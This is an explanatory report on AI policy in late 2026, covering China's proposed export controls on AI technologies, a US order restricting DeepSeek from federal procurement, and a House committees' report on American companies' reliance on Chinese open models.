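On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict that of 26, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 related to AI. According to 荣, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

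- training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times V3's pretraining
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The draft is lenient about how models are used. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 explains that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore be exempt in practice, even though K3 exceeds the size limit and V4-Pro ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 wouldn't qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

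The papers that engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic can read today would therefore remain available. The effect on new papers is less clear, because a method isn't public until someone publishes it. Brand and Lambert understand that open-source technology would get automatic approval. If so, little would change at first, but companies would need permission for something they now do without it, and the ministry could later refuse. But the draft restricts private transfers, such as licensing a method to a foreign company, while exempting public ones. This would give a Chinese developer that wants foreign companies to use its technology an extra reason to publish.

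The government says it aims to manage risk as AI spreads into sensitive fields and to protect international technical cooperation. 荣 also connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale. Brand and Lambert report that people they trust think the draft is more likely meant to prevent another such sale than to control frontier models. The restrictions on selling technology and transferring control of companies fit that explanation.

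China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports several objections. The trade lawyer Ting Peng warned that the registration requirement could affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, thought the United States might soon retaliate. The consultant Leonhard Xu said companies had to register exports immediately, including those already under way, but that an export control usually isn't a ban.

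### The American order on DeepSeek

In October, the US Department of Homeland Security also issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models from procurement by civilian federal agencies. Reuters had reported in July that the United States was holding off on adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China's commerce ministry opposes such measures, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

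The order concerns what agencies buy, so it doesn't stop anyone from reading a DeepSeek paper or building a model with latent attention. But Brand and Lambert point out that it's unclear how the order applies to models that other companies fine-tune from DeepSeek's or train on their outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for instance, have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models for training. A broad reading could shut an American company out of government work because of how it made its training data, even if it designed and trained the model itself.

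A broad reading could also make borrowing harder to trace. Nvidia and Thinking Machines have openly credited DeepSeek's work. If government customers started treating any link to DeepSeek as a problem, companies would have a reason to leave out this credit, even for a method that carries no security risk.

### The House committees' report

The two House committees published their report in November, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress was warned about Huawei's products in 2012 but later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. The committees expect open models to be even harder to trace, because anyone can download, alter and rename one, then build it into another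 product. They also worry about misuse, citing public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Their recommendations come under five headings, none of which is directed at published research: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The heading on extraction concerns the dispute over distillation, in which methods flow mainly from leaders to followers.

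The committees' warning about dependence applies much more to models than to methods. A company that builds its product on a Chinese model may need updates from the developer, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the report. By contrast, a company that has learned from a DeepSeek paper how to balance the load across a model's experts needs nothing more from DeepSeek. Restrictions on models could still reduce the flow of methods indirectly, if Chinese developers lost foreign customers and the influence that helps make publishing worthwhile.

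Zuckerberg objects to any restrictions on foreign open models. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that the United States should instead remove what makes it harder for American open models to compete, including disadvantages in training data. His company would benefit from that, but the committees also put an American alternative first. One candidate is Beam, from the American startup Reflection, which Brand and Lambert consider the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Whether such models would replace the Chinese research that leaders can now read depends on what their developers publish with them.
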